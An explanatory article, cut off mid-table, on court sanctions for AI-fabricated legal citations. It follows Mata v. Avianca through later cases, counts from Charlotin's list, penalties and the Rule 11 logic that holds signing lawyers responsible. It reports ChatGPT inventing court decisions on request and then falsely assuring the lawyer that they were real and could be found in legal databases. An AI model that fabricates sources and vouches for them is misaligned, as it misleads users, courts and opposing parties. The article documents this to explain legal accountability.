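# Court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations: why lawyers were held responsible and what that meant for the models

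## What happened in Mata v. Avianca?

An AI-fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a judicial decision that does not exist, or to words that a real decision does not contain, based on false text from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, courts have penalised lawyers and people representing themselves for a growing number of such filings. The companies that built the software have rarely been party to the proceedings. The effect on the software is unclear. Punishing users may have weakened the demand for more truthful systems, moved it elsewhere, or left it unchanged.

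*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, an injury claim against a Colombian airline in the federal trial court in Manhattan, brought the problem to wide notice. The injured man's lawyers filed an argument that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had generated. When the judge asked to see the decisions, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT and filed its output. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the events in 51 numbered findings. Those findings and the lawyers' sworn statements are the best record of the case, and some press accounts differ from them.

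### Citations, sanctions and Rule 11

In a common-law system such as the American one, judges' past decisions form part of the law, so a lawyer who wants a judge to apply a rule cites an earlier case in which a court applied it. The judge normally has to follow the decision if it came from a higher court in the same system, and decisions from other courts can still persuade. The judge and the other side use the citation to find the decision and read it. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" means a 2019 ruling of the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A lawyer who cites a case vouches that the decision exists and that it supports the point.

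A sanction is a penalty a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, or a referral to the body that disciplines lawyers. In federal civil cases, the usual basis is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The other side can ask for a sanction, or the judge can start the process alone by issuing a show-cause order, which directs the lawyer or party to explain why the court should not sanction them.

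### A late claim and a new search tool

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in July 2020. Avianca was in bankruptcy, which froze the suit. After the bankruptcy ended, the two sides agreed to drop the case so that Mata could refile it, which he did on 2 February 2022, nearly two and a half years after the flight. Avianca moved the new case to federal court. In January 2023 it asked Judge Castel to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage, gives passengers two years to sue.

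To get past the two-year limit, Mata's lawyers had to argue either that New York's three-year limit applied instead or that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused ("tolled") the two-year one. The second argument involved both treaty law and bankruptcy law, and Steven Schwartz, who had to research it, knew neither well. He had practised for about thirty years at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, a small firm that mostly handled injury and workers' compensation claims in state courts and agencies. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who was, signed the papers while Schwartz did the work.

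The firm had no subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two large commercial databases of American law. It used Fastcase, a cheaper one. *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), in which the lawyers for Schwartz and the firm opposed any sanction, explained that a billing error had cut off the firm's access to the federal part of Fastcase. Schwartz then tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. He gave his reasons in a declaration of 6 June 2023, much of which appears in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. He had heard of the program from his college-aged children and from articles about AI in business and law, and he thought it was a very sophisticated search engine.

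Schwartz attached the record of his session, and Judge Castel went through it. Schwartz began by telling the program to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy tolls the time limit under the Montreal Convention. The reply described the treaty and the bankruptcy stay in general terms, stated that the limit depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues (though courts have generally held that the Convention aims at uniform limits), and then affirmed the conclusion he had asked for. It cited no cases, so he asked for them, writing "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

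In each of those requests, Schwartz assumed that supporting decisions existed and did not ask whether courts had ruled the other way. When he asked to see a decision itself, the program replied "Certainly!" and gave what it called a brief excerpt, with a case caption, legal analysis and further citations. He later admitted that the missing full text should have made him more sceptical, but at the time he supposed that the program was selecting the passages relevant to him.

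### How a model writes a citation to nothing

Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, their New York Times report on the later court hearing, described the mechanism in a sentence: such programs work out which fragments of text should follow others, from a statistical model built on billions of examples. A legal citation suits that process very well, because its form hardly varies. Two names stand on either side of a "v."; then come a volume number, the abbreviation of a series, a page number, a court and a year. In answer to a request for airline cases, an airline is a likely second name, and a number in the hundreds is a likely volume of the Federal Reporter. A model can learn all of this from the thousands of real citations in its training text. Whether a case called *Varghese* begins on page 1339 of volume 925 is a different sort of matter, a single fact,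 which the model may never have encountered and which the process of writing likely text does not include looking up. The result can be correct in every feature except that there is no such case. The same process supplies the judges' names, the docket number and the quotations, and it supplies the reply if the user asks whether the case is real. (OpenAI later added an explanation of its own, that training rewards guessing.)

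### From objection to admission

LoDuca signed the ten-page brief, declared under penalty of perjury that its contents were true, and filed it on 1 March 2023. He had read it for style, "looking for a flow" as he told the court, but had not opened any of the decisions it cited.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they had been "unable to locate most of the case law cited", and that the few decisions they could find did not support the points at issue. They listed seven that they could not find. Castel noticed that they had put these in quotation marks, which set them apart from real cases that Mata's side had misused. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither man withdrew the brief or offered the court an explanation. Schwartz testified that he had thought a case might be unpublished or difficult to access, but "I just never thought it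 could be made up."

The court also searched for the cases and could not find them. On 11 and 12 April, Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions and warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not comply. Schwartz understood from this that the judge had been unable to find the cases. LoDuca got another week by falsely writing that he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one who was away, and the lie hid that he was doing the work.

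On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit (a written statement under oath) that Schwartz had drafted for him. Schwartz had found two of the nine decisions on Fastcase. He could not find a third, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, at the citation given, and the affidavit stated this. He had gone back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six and attached the excerpts it generated. The affidavit attributed them to an unnamed "online database" and did not mention ChatGPT.

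The main example was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which was also the first case in the brief. It purported to be a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision on exactly the disputed question. In *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) reported that the Eleventh Circuit's clerk had no record of any party named Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010. The docket number belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the page cited fell inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court.

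The text of the fake opinion was no better than its citation. Castel found that it began as a wrongful-death claim over George Scaria Varghese, then became the complaint of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish Varghese filed for one kind of bankruptcy and was later in another. The excerpt broke off without a conclusion. "Its legal analysis is gibberish," Castel wrote. But two of the three judges it named do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third sits on the Fifth, which seemed possible because appeals courts borrow judges from one another.

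The other exhibits had similar faults. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confused the District of Columbia with Washington State and cited itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* referred to a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy of which there is no public record. *Miller* was potentially the most serious of the six because it was attributed to the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Manhattan.

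Castel counted six fake decisions: *Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*. The lawyers accepted that count. Finance Colombia, a business news site, reported twelve. It may have included six further decisions cited in the text of *Varghese* that do not exist, or do not exist at the citation given. Of the real cases in the brief, only one fully supported the point for which Mata's lawyers had cited it, and one other did so in part.

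The court issued a show-cause order on 4 May. The first admission came on 25 May, when Schwartz (2023) named the six cases in a sworn statement, *Affidavit*, and wrote that ChatGPT had provided them. Avianca's lawyers had first reported ten weeks earlier that they could not find the cases.

### When did he ask whether the cases were real?

The best-known detail of the case is that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. He submitted undated screenshots from his phone that showed him asking "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison, who reconstructed the events from the court docket in an early article, *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, could say only that the exchange happened "at some point" because the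 screenshots had no date.

It matters a great deal when Schwartz asked ChatGPT about its reliability. In May, he wrote that it had "assured the reliability of its content", which reads as though he received the assurance before the filings. In his June declaration, he said he asked only after the show-cause order of 4 May, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that the program was responding without regard for truth. His lawyers, Maulsby and colleagues, did not settle on either version. They placed the question after 4 May in their statement of facts, but some pages later argued that Schwartz had seen no need "at the time" to doubt the answer.

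If the June account is right, the assurance influenced neither the brief nor the April affidavit, and the familiar account of a lawyer who checked with the chatbot before filing is wrong. Before filing, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for the text of the decisions, but this check relied on the same source. He had also looked for the full *Varghese* decision elsewhere and failed to find it. His testimony left unclear whether he did this before the March brief or only before the April affidavit. Castel thought the timing mattered little, because in either case Schwartz submitted a document to the court knowing that he had failed to find the decision, and did not disclose it.

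### What the lawyers and the press blamed

In his May affidavit, Schwartz said that he had relied on a source "that has revealed itself to be unreliable" and that he was at fault for not confirming what it gave him. At the hearing on 8 June, Weiser and Schweber reported, he put more of the blame on the program, saying, "I continued to be duped by ChatGPT."

His lawyers, Maulsby and colleagues, argued that he had mistaken a text generator for a search engine, that favourable press coverage had encouraged the mistake, and that the warnings on ChatGPT's site were too vague to correct it. They wrote that a notice that the program "may occasionally generate incorrect information" could apply to almost any web search and would hardly lead a reasonable person to expect invented court opinions. They cited an article in The Verge, a technology site, whose author argued that OpenAI was not doing enough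 to make ChatGPT's limits clear. In their view, his conduct showed "poor judgment" at most, not an intent to deceive.

Early coverage focused mostly on the lawyers' use of ChatGPT. The D&O Diary, a legal blog, warned in *AI is not quite ready to replace the lawyers* (2023) that anyone who uses ChatGPT as a substitute for legal research is in danger. Lat (2023), in *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, a newsletter on the legal profession, named Schwartz and LoDuca lawyers of the week and listed getting lawyers into trouble among the things the chatbot does well. Fortune (2023) carried a wire report in which the two men "blamed ChatGPT for tricking them". Willison (2023) was among the dissenters, arguing in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* that the page's warning about "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" was clearly inadequate. He was answering those who said that Schwartz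 should have read it.

Five weeks before the brief of 1 March, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted OpenAI's own statement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Still, it is believable that a first-time user would not realize from this that the program could invent a federal appeals decision with a docket number and a panel of judges. Ignorance explains the brief fairly well, but it explains the affidavit of 25 April much less well, because by then the other side, the court and Schwartz himself had all failed to find the cases.

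### The order of 22 June

Castel drew the line at about the same place. Had the lawyers come clean soon after Avianca's reply, or after his own orders in April, "the record now would look quite different", he wrote. This was partly a point about candour and partly a point about the legal test. Since he had opened the proceedings himself, the precedents of the Second Circuit required him to find bad faith before he could impose a sanction; carelessness was not enough. (Why the signer answers at all, and how the required degree of fault varies, is a larger subject.)

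The judge based his finding of bad faith on conscious avoidance and on a series of false or misleading statements to the court. Conscious avoidance means knowing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Schwartz met that test because he had searched for *Varghese* and *Zicherman* without finding them and still gave the court no explanation. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," the judge wrote. Schwartz had also sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that he had done no other research apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase.

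Castel's finding of bad faith against Schwartz depended on the delay, but he held that LoDuca had already broken the rule in bad faith when he signed the March brief. LoDuca had not known about ChatGPT, but he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and signed without making any inquiry. He made matters worse by swearing to the April affidavit with no basis for knowing whether it was true, and by inventing a vacation.

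The judge also described the harm that fake opinions cause. The other side spends time and money exposing them, the court loses time for other cases, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. The judges falsely named on the opinions suffer damage to their reputations. The judge gave an example from the sanctions proceedings. Schwartz's defence lawyers had listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief responding to the show-cause orders, but they noticed the mistake and corrected it.

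Castel held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision, enclosing the order, the hearing transcript and the April filing. He did not require an apology because, he reasoned, a compelled apology is not sincere. He ordered no further training because the firm had already arranged some, and no payment to Avianca because it had not asked for its legal fees. He counted in the lawyers' favour their clean disciplinary records, evident remorse, lack of financial motive and the publicity they had already endured. The court dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

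Judge Castel wrote in his opening paragraph that "there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance," but that existing rules make lawyers the gatekeepers of what they file. He did not say whether ChatGPT was a reliable tool, or how a lawyer might tell. He found that it had fabricated the cases, and he described the prompts that led to them. He made no finding about how the program works, how often it produces false citations, or whether OpenAI's warnings were adequate, although Schwartz's lawyers had shown him the warnings. He could decide the case without resolving these questions because Rule 11 concerned what the people who presented the papers had known and done, and OpenAI was not a party.

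## How often has it happened since, and what penalties followed?

Castel's order of June 2023 was one of the first of its kind. Most counts of later cases come from one list, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions from around the world that deal with false AI output, including some that readers send him. His list had 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 when it checked the list on 12 October, 1,492 of them American. The October figure is second-hand but plausible, because it implies about five new decisions a day, roughly as fast as the list had been growing since the end of 2025.

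### What the list counts

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed a party's use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that the party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is generally not enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation, which he calls a judgment call. Most entries concern fabricated citations, and a few concern other AI-generated arguments. He leaves out fake citations that no court has connected with AI, and he cannot include those that nobody noticed.

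An entry therefore records that a judge wrote about the problem, and often the judge did little more. Of the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 20 ended in a warning alone and nine had no recorded outcome. Only five ordered someone to pay a fine or costs. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge refused to sanction a lawyer who had taken a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, because the lawyer had not acted recklessly or in bad faith. Judges were gentler with people who had no lawyer. Of the 28 self-represented litigants, 16 received only a warning, compared with four of the 22 lawyers. Two weeks is a small sample, but figures for a full year also show that fines are the exception. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, reports fines or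 similar payments in 97 of the 524 American entries for 2025, and referrals for discipline in 59.

### Growth, and who filed

Langham also broke down the American entries by year, as of 27 July 2026. The table combines her figures with Vaquill's counts of lawyers for 2023 and 2024.

| Year of decision | US decisions | Involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 |
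| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 |

Nearly all the others involved self-represented litigants, 308 of them in 2025 and 405 in the first seven months of 2026. Judges were responsible for four entries in each year. By October, Vaquill had counted 885 American decisions about self-represented litigants (about 59 per cent) and 587 about lawyers (about 39 per cent).

The worldwide total rose in the same way. MPR News (2025) put it at 206 in July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 at the end of December, with about 90 per cent of those decisions written that year. Some countries have their own lists, with different rules. The barrister Matthew Lee's list for the United Kingdom reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations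 Tracker*).

Some of the jump between 2024 and 2025 may come from how Charlotin built the list. The earliest press coverage he mentions dates from May 2025, so he probably gathered many of the older decisions some time after they were issued, when they were harder to find. He told NPR, in remarks carried by MPR News, that there had been very few cases before April 2025 and that they were now "popping up every day". He also suspected there were many more he had not recorded.

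### Which law firms?

Most of the lawyers on the list come from very small firms. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a study published by Stanford, Riana Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved lawyers or paralegals. After she removed a duplicate and two cases that actually concerned self-represented litigants, she had 114, dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She used the court orders, and the dockets where the orders were unclear, to identify which side had filed the false material and which firm had prepared it. She took each firm's size from its website or trade sources, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer without a website worked alone.

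The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because more than one firm worked on some briefs. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90 per cent of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 64 cases and for the defendant in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family disputes, which are harder to classify this way. Mata's lawyers, a small firm acting for an injured plaintiff, were typical.

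The study cannot show that solo practitioners are the most careless users of AI. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she had no figures for how many briefs such lawyers file, with or without AI. If they wrote 90 per cent of all AI-assisted briefs, her result would mean that they were no worse than anyone else. She offers a reasonable explanation, which is that lawyers in small offices have heavy caseloads and little help, so a fast drafting tool is attractive and nobody is available to check its work.

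### The range of penalties

Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reported that in one of the milder cases, in May 2026, a federal judge in Maine imposed no fine but told the lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up procedures at the lawyer's firm to prevent a repetition.

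Heavier penalties have usually followed from what the lawyer did after filing. An early example is *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case decided five months after *Mata*. According to Vaquill, the lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, did not alert the court, and falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, but he would serve only 90 days if he completed two years' probation.

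In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a Ninth Circuit immigration case, the opening brief cited two nonexistent decisions and twice quoted words that do not appear in the opinion cited, according to an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, We're Having a Hard Time Believing That* (2025). The lawyers called these typographical errors and repeatedly denied that AI had produced them. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reported that they eventually admitted their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that they had not checked the citations. The appeals court found that they had made false statements, knowingly or recklessly, at every later step, including in other cases. In June 2026, although their clients had won the underlying case, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it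 for six months. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first moved to correct the brief.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in the federal court in Oregon, an attempted correction removed the fake cases from the brief but kept the statements of law they had supported. In December 2025, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. A further order in March 2026 brought the total sanctions to $110,204.38, the largest amount Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. Charlotin's figures combine fines with awards of the other side's legal fees, so this total is not comparable with the $5,000 fine in *Mata*.

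In Judge John Bush's *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers whose appeal briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. When the court ordered them to explain, they refused to give a substantive answer and accused it of harassment, according to the law firm Reminger. The judges ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000 and made them jointly responsible for the other side's legal fees on appeal and for double the usual court costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) pointed out that the court did not expressly find that AI was involved. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

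*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the same Manhattan court as *Mata*, shows what can happen when a lawyer repeatedly files false citations. According to the National Law Review (2026), the defendant's lawyer filed a motion to dismiss in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. Judge Failla ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. While that order was pending, he filed a proposed reply brief with yet another. Under oath, he said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself, although he admitted he could use proper research tools at a bar library.

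On 5 February 2026 Failla found bad faith on the ground of conscious avoidance, as Castel had, and entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a decision on its defence. She weighed five factors, including the harm to the other side and whether the lawyer had corrected his errors, but his persistence after explicit warnings decided the matter. On 9 October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had exposed the fake citations, after cutting the fees by a tenth, mainly because he practised alone and had limited means.

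Courts continued to penalize lawyers that autumn. On 13 November the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years. According to UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*, she admitted using AI but called the results "citation errors", although many were repeated and a quick search of the court's own database would have exposed them. On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. When a federal judge asked her for four cases that did not exist, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions, and she admitted the truth only under questioning. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients, one of whose disputes ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so her suspension does not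 show what the penalty for fake citations alone would be.

The judges in *Lnu* said plainly that concealment mattered to the penalty, as Castel had. A Delaware ruling of 13 November allows a comparison. Goble, in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*, a personal newsletter, describes a senior lawyer who signed a brief full of invented quotations and later accepted full responsibility. He was fined $2,500, the same amount as each lawyer in *Lnu*, but Goble mentions no suspension. That difference fits what the judges said about candour, but the cases also differ in the number of fabrications, the lawyers' other misconduct and the court, and no one has separated these influences statistically.

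Admitting the error does not always spare a lawyer a severe penalty, because some judges consider the failure to check serious enough to warrant one. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides had cited invented cases. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge removed all four lawyers in June 2026 and barred two of them from her district for two years, criticising their "practice of blindly relying on technology".

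### Do sanctions deter?

Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's list, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). The yearly totals seem to support him, but they can't show whether sanctions deter, because the number of decisions depends on how many people draft with AI, how many of them file without checking, and how many of the errors a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are aimed mainly at filing without checking. If ten times as many lawyers had drafted with AI in 2025 as in 2024, and fear of a fine had made each of them half as likely to skip the check, the number of false filings would still have grown fivefold.

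Detection has very probably improved. In 2023, Avianca's lawyers and Judge Castel had little reason to suspect that a case they could not find had been made up by AI, but by 2026 this was an obvious possibility. Charlotin's automated checker found at least two fabrications in a Kansas filing where the court had not established any. Failla's fee award also gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to look for fabrications.

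The monthly pace within 2026 is also less alarming than the yearly totals. American decisions came at a little under 100 a month up to late July, and Charlotin's American total grew by about 100 a month from then until October. If AI use was still spreading, this steady rate could mean that people were checking its output more, or equally that judges had stopped writing about every instance. Late additions to the list may still change the figures.

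A better test is to compare lawyers with self-represented litigants. Lawyers can lose their licences, and their professional press covers these cases, while someone who goes to court once has probably never heard of *Mata*. If sanctions deterred lawyers, their share of the decisions should shrink. It was 36 per cent in 2023, 38 in 2024, 40 in 2025 and 38 in the first part of 2026. These figures are evidence against a large deterrent effect, but the evidence is weak because the early numbers are tiny and AI use may have grown faster among lawyers than among self-represented litigants.

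Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, though one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Many of the lawyers who appeared only once had been caught too recently to have had much chance to reoffend. Some lawyers do not stop even during the proceedings. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that counsel in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem and told the judges that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes *LiveVideo*, in which the brief opposing sanctions for fake citations also contained fake citations.

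To deter lawyers, a threat also has to be credible and known. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that declined to sanction a lawyer for such errors. One judge dissented, pointing to penalties the same court had imposed in other recent cases. Pfefferkorn observed that dozens of new cases had followed the American Bar Association's formal warning of July 2024, and concluded that some lawyers never see the warnings. That cannot explain the case of the Delaware lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check the software's output.

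## Why do courts hold the signing lawyer responsible and not the software?

The rules that judges apply to false citations govern the people who present papers to a court. A lawyer who files a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. If the brief cites a case that does not exist and the lawyer never tried to read it, that certification is false, whether the case came from ChatGPT, a junior colleague or the client. The software company certified nothing, and usually nobody in the case has brought a claim against it.

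### From a missing case to an order to explain

A sanctions case usually begins when someone looks up a citation and finds nothing. In *Mata* the other side noticed first, but sometimes the court's own staff do. The main English judgment on the subject, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), describes one such case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an £89.4 million claim. A judicial assistant in London checked 45 citations and found that 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge considering the papers.

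The next step is an order to explain. Rule 11(c)(3), as Castel quoted it in *Mata*, lets a federal trial judge order "an attorney, law firm, or party" to show cause why their conduct did not break the rule. A software company is none of these unless it is a party to the case. The lawyer therefore gives the answers, and the judge's record consists mostly of what the lawyer did, knew and is willing to admit.

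The judge measures those answers against Rule 11(b). Anyone who presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies that its legal arguments "are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument" for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". People who represent themselves make the same certification.

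If the certificate was false, Rule 11(c)(1) allows a court to sanction any attorney, law firm or party that broke the rule "or is responsible for the violation". That phrase covers only attorneys, firms and parties, even though people might ordinarily call a chatbot's maker responsible for what the chatbot invents. Castel relied on the phrase to sanction Schwartz, who had written the *Mata* brief without signing it.

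The rule was narrower before 1993. The signature certified that "the signer has read the pleading", and the sanction fell "upon the person who signed", according to the text in a 1991 Supreme Court case on the legal website Justia. In 1989 the Supreme Court read this literally and held that only the individual signer was liable, not the law firm. Today the rule also covers the signer's colleagues, and the firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule's drafters have never extended it to the suppliers of databases, reference books or software.

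Courts are severe towards lawyers who stay silent largely because the rule also covers "later advocating" a filing. A lawyer who learns that a cited case is false and leaves the brief in place is still advocating that brief. Castel, following the official note to the 1993 amendment, treated a failure to correct the brief as sanctionable in itself, so what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning mattered legally.

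Rule 11 does not punish lawyers for misreading a precedent or for losing an argument to change the law. Judge Castel held that a fake opinion falls outside this protection because it is not existing law and gives no serious ground for changing the law. The rule also limited the penalty to what would deter the lawyers or "others similarly situated", meaning other people who file papers, from doing the same. It gives judges no way to push a developer to improve its model.

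Judges have other powers, most of which also apply to lawyers or parties. A federal statute, section 1927 of Title 28, lets them charge a lawyer for the costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Appeals courts can discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" under Rule 46(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Every federal court also has inherent power to protect its own proceedings without relying on a written rule. In *LiveVideo*, where even the brief opposing sanctions contained fake citations, the judge used section 1927 and inherent power to award $85,056 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review.

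A court's inherent power to impose sanctions would be hard to use against a developer, even though it isn't limited to certain people. Castel noted that this power requires bad faith, and a company that does not know a brief exists can hardly act in bad faith towards the court that receives it.

### The duty to read

In *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, set a minimum for the inquiry a lawyer must make. The lawyer, Jae Lee, cited only two court decisions in her reply brief, and one of them, *Matter of Bourguignon*, did not exist. When the court ordered her to provide a copy, she replied two days late that she was "unable to furnish" one. Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases* reproduces passages from her explanation. She said she had spent considerable time looking for a case on how to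 estimate an injured worker's wages, and asked ChatGPT when she could find nothing to support a point she thought uncontroversial. She added that ChatGPT had been reliable before, for instance in finding sources for an "antic furniture key".

Lee also asked the judges for restraint. *Park v. Kim*, a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, reports that she called ChatGPT a significant technological advance and suggested that a prudent court would advise lawyers to be careful with it. The judges instead referred her to the court's grievance panel. In a passage excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, they wrote that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. They saw no other way to ensure that arguments based on those authorities had support in existing law.

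*Rule 11 and AI* (Sumer, 2024), a post on a law-course blog, quotes the judges' finding that Lee apparently "made no inquiry, much less the reasonable inquiry required by Rule 11". The court was concerned with the authority she had put before it, and the time she said she had spent on research included no attempt to read that case, *Bourguignon*.

This minimum makes the quality of the software almost irrelevant to whether the lawyer broke the rule. A lawyer who opens every cited case will catch an invented one whether the tool invents one in three citations or one in a thousand. Filing citations without opening any of the cases breaks the rule even if they all turn out to be correct, although the violation will then probably go unnoticed.

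Rule 11 did not require this result, because an inquiry only has to be "reasonable under the circumstances", and a very reliable source could be one of those circumstances. Courts accept some reliance on others for facts. Castel discussed an earlier case, *Braun*, in which a court declined to sanction a junior lawyer who had trusted a client's signed statement and the firm's files. *Gharavi v. Google*, where the false citation came from Bloomberg Law, suggests that a respectable source can still protect a lawyer from a finding of recklessness or bad faith. But a lawyer can rarely verify a client's whole account of events, while anyone with access to a database can look up a citation in minutes. That difference is probably the best justification for the strict rule in *Park*.

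Other judges have said they do not object to AI as such. In *Enterprise v. Shvo* (2024), a New York judge found the filing of false citations frivolous under a state rule, and quoted an earlier decision that the offence was the lawyer's failure to review what the AI produced. Sharp compared the duty to check AI research with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. A trainee can explain where a case came from and may also face discipline, whereas with software only the person who used it can answer for the error.

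*Al-Haroun* is a good test of the principle because the research came from the client, who had used public AI tools for part of it. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it in his own witness statement. The client apologised and tried to absolve Hussain. Sharp accepted that the client had not meant to mislead anyone, but held that his errors did not excuse his lawyer. She gave more weight to presenting the citations than to producing them. She declined to refer a barrister who had seen the material and advised against the application, because he had not put it before the court and there was a dispute about what he had advised.

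Language Log, a linguistics blog, took a similar view of *Park* and called ChatGPT a tool for which Lee bore the whole responsibility. The same post said OpenAI is liable if its programs reproduce newspaper articles without permission. These positions are compatible because the judge in a copyright suit decides who is responsible for the copying, while the judge in a sanctions hearing decides whether a lawyer kept a promise to the court. Finding that the lawyer broke that promise does not clear OpenAI of anything.

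### Four kinds of fault

Commentary on these cases often uses "negligence" for several failings. Each failing has its own test, and a lawyer can be guilty of one without the others.

| Kind of fault | Test | Who acts on it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The lawyer's care fell below the professional standard, and the client lost something as a result | The client, by suing | Damages paid to the client |
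| Objectively unreasonable inquiry | A reasonable lawyer would have checked more; sincere belief is no defence | The judge, typically at the other side's request | A fine, legal fees or training |
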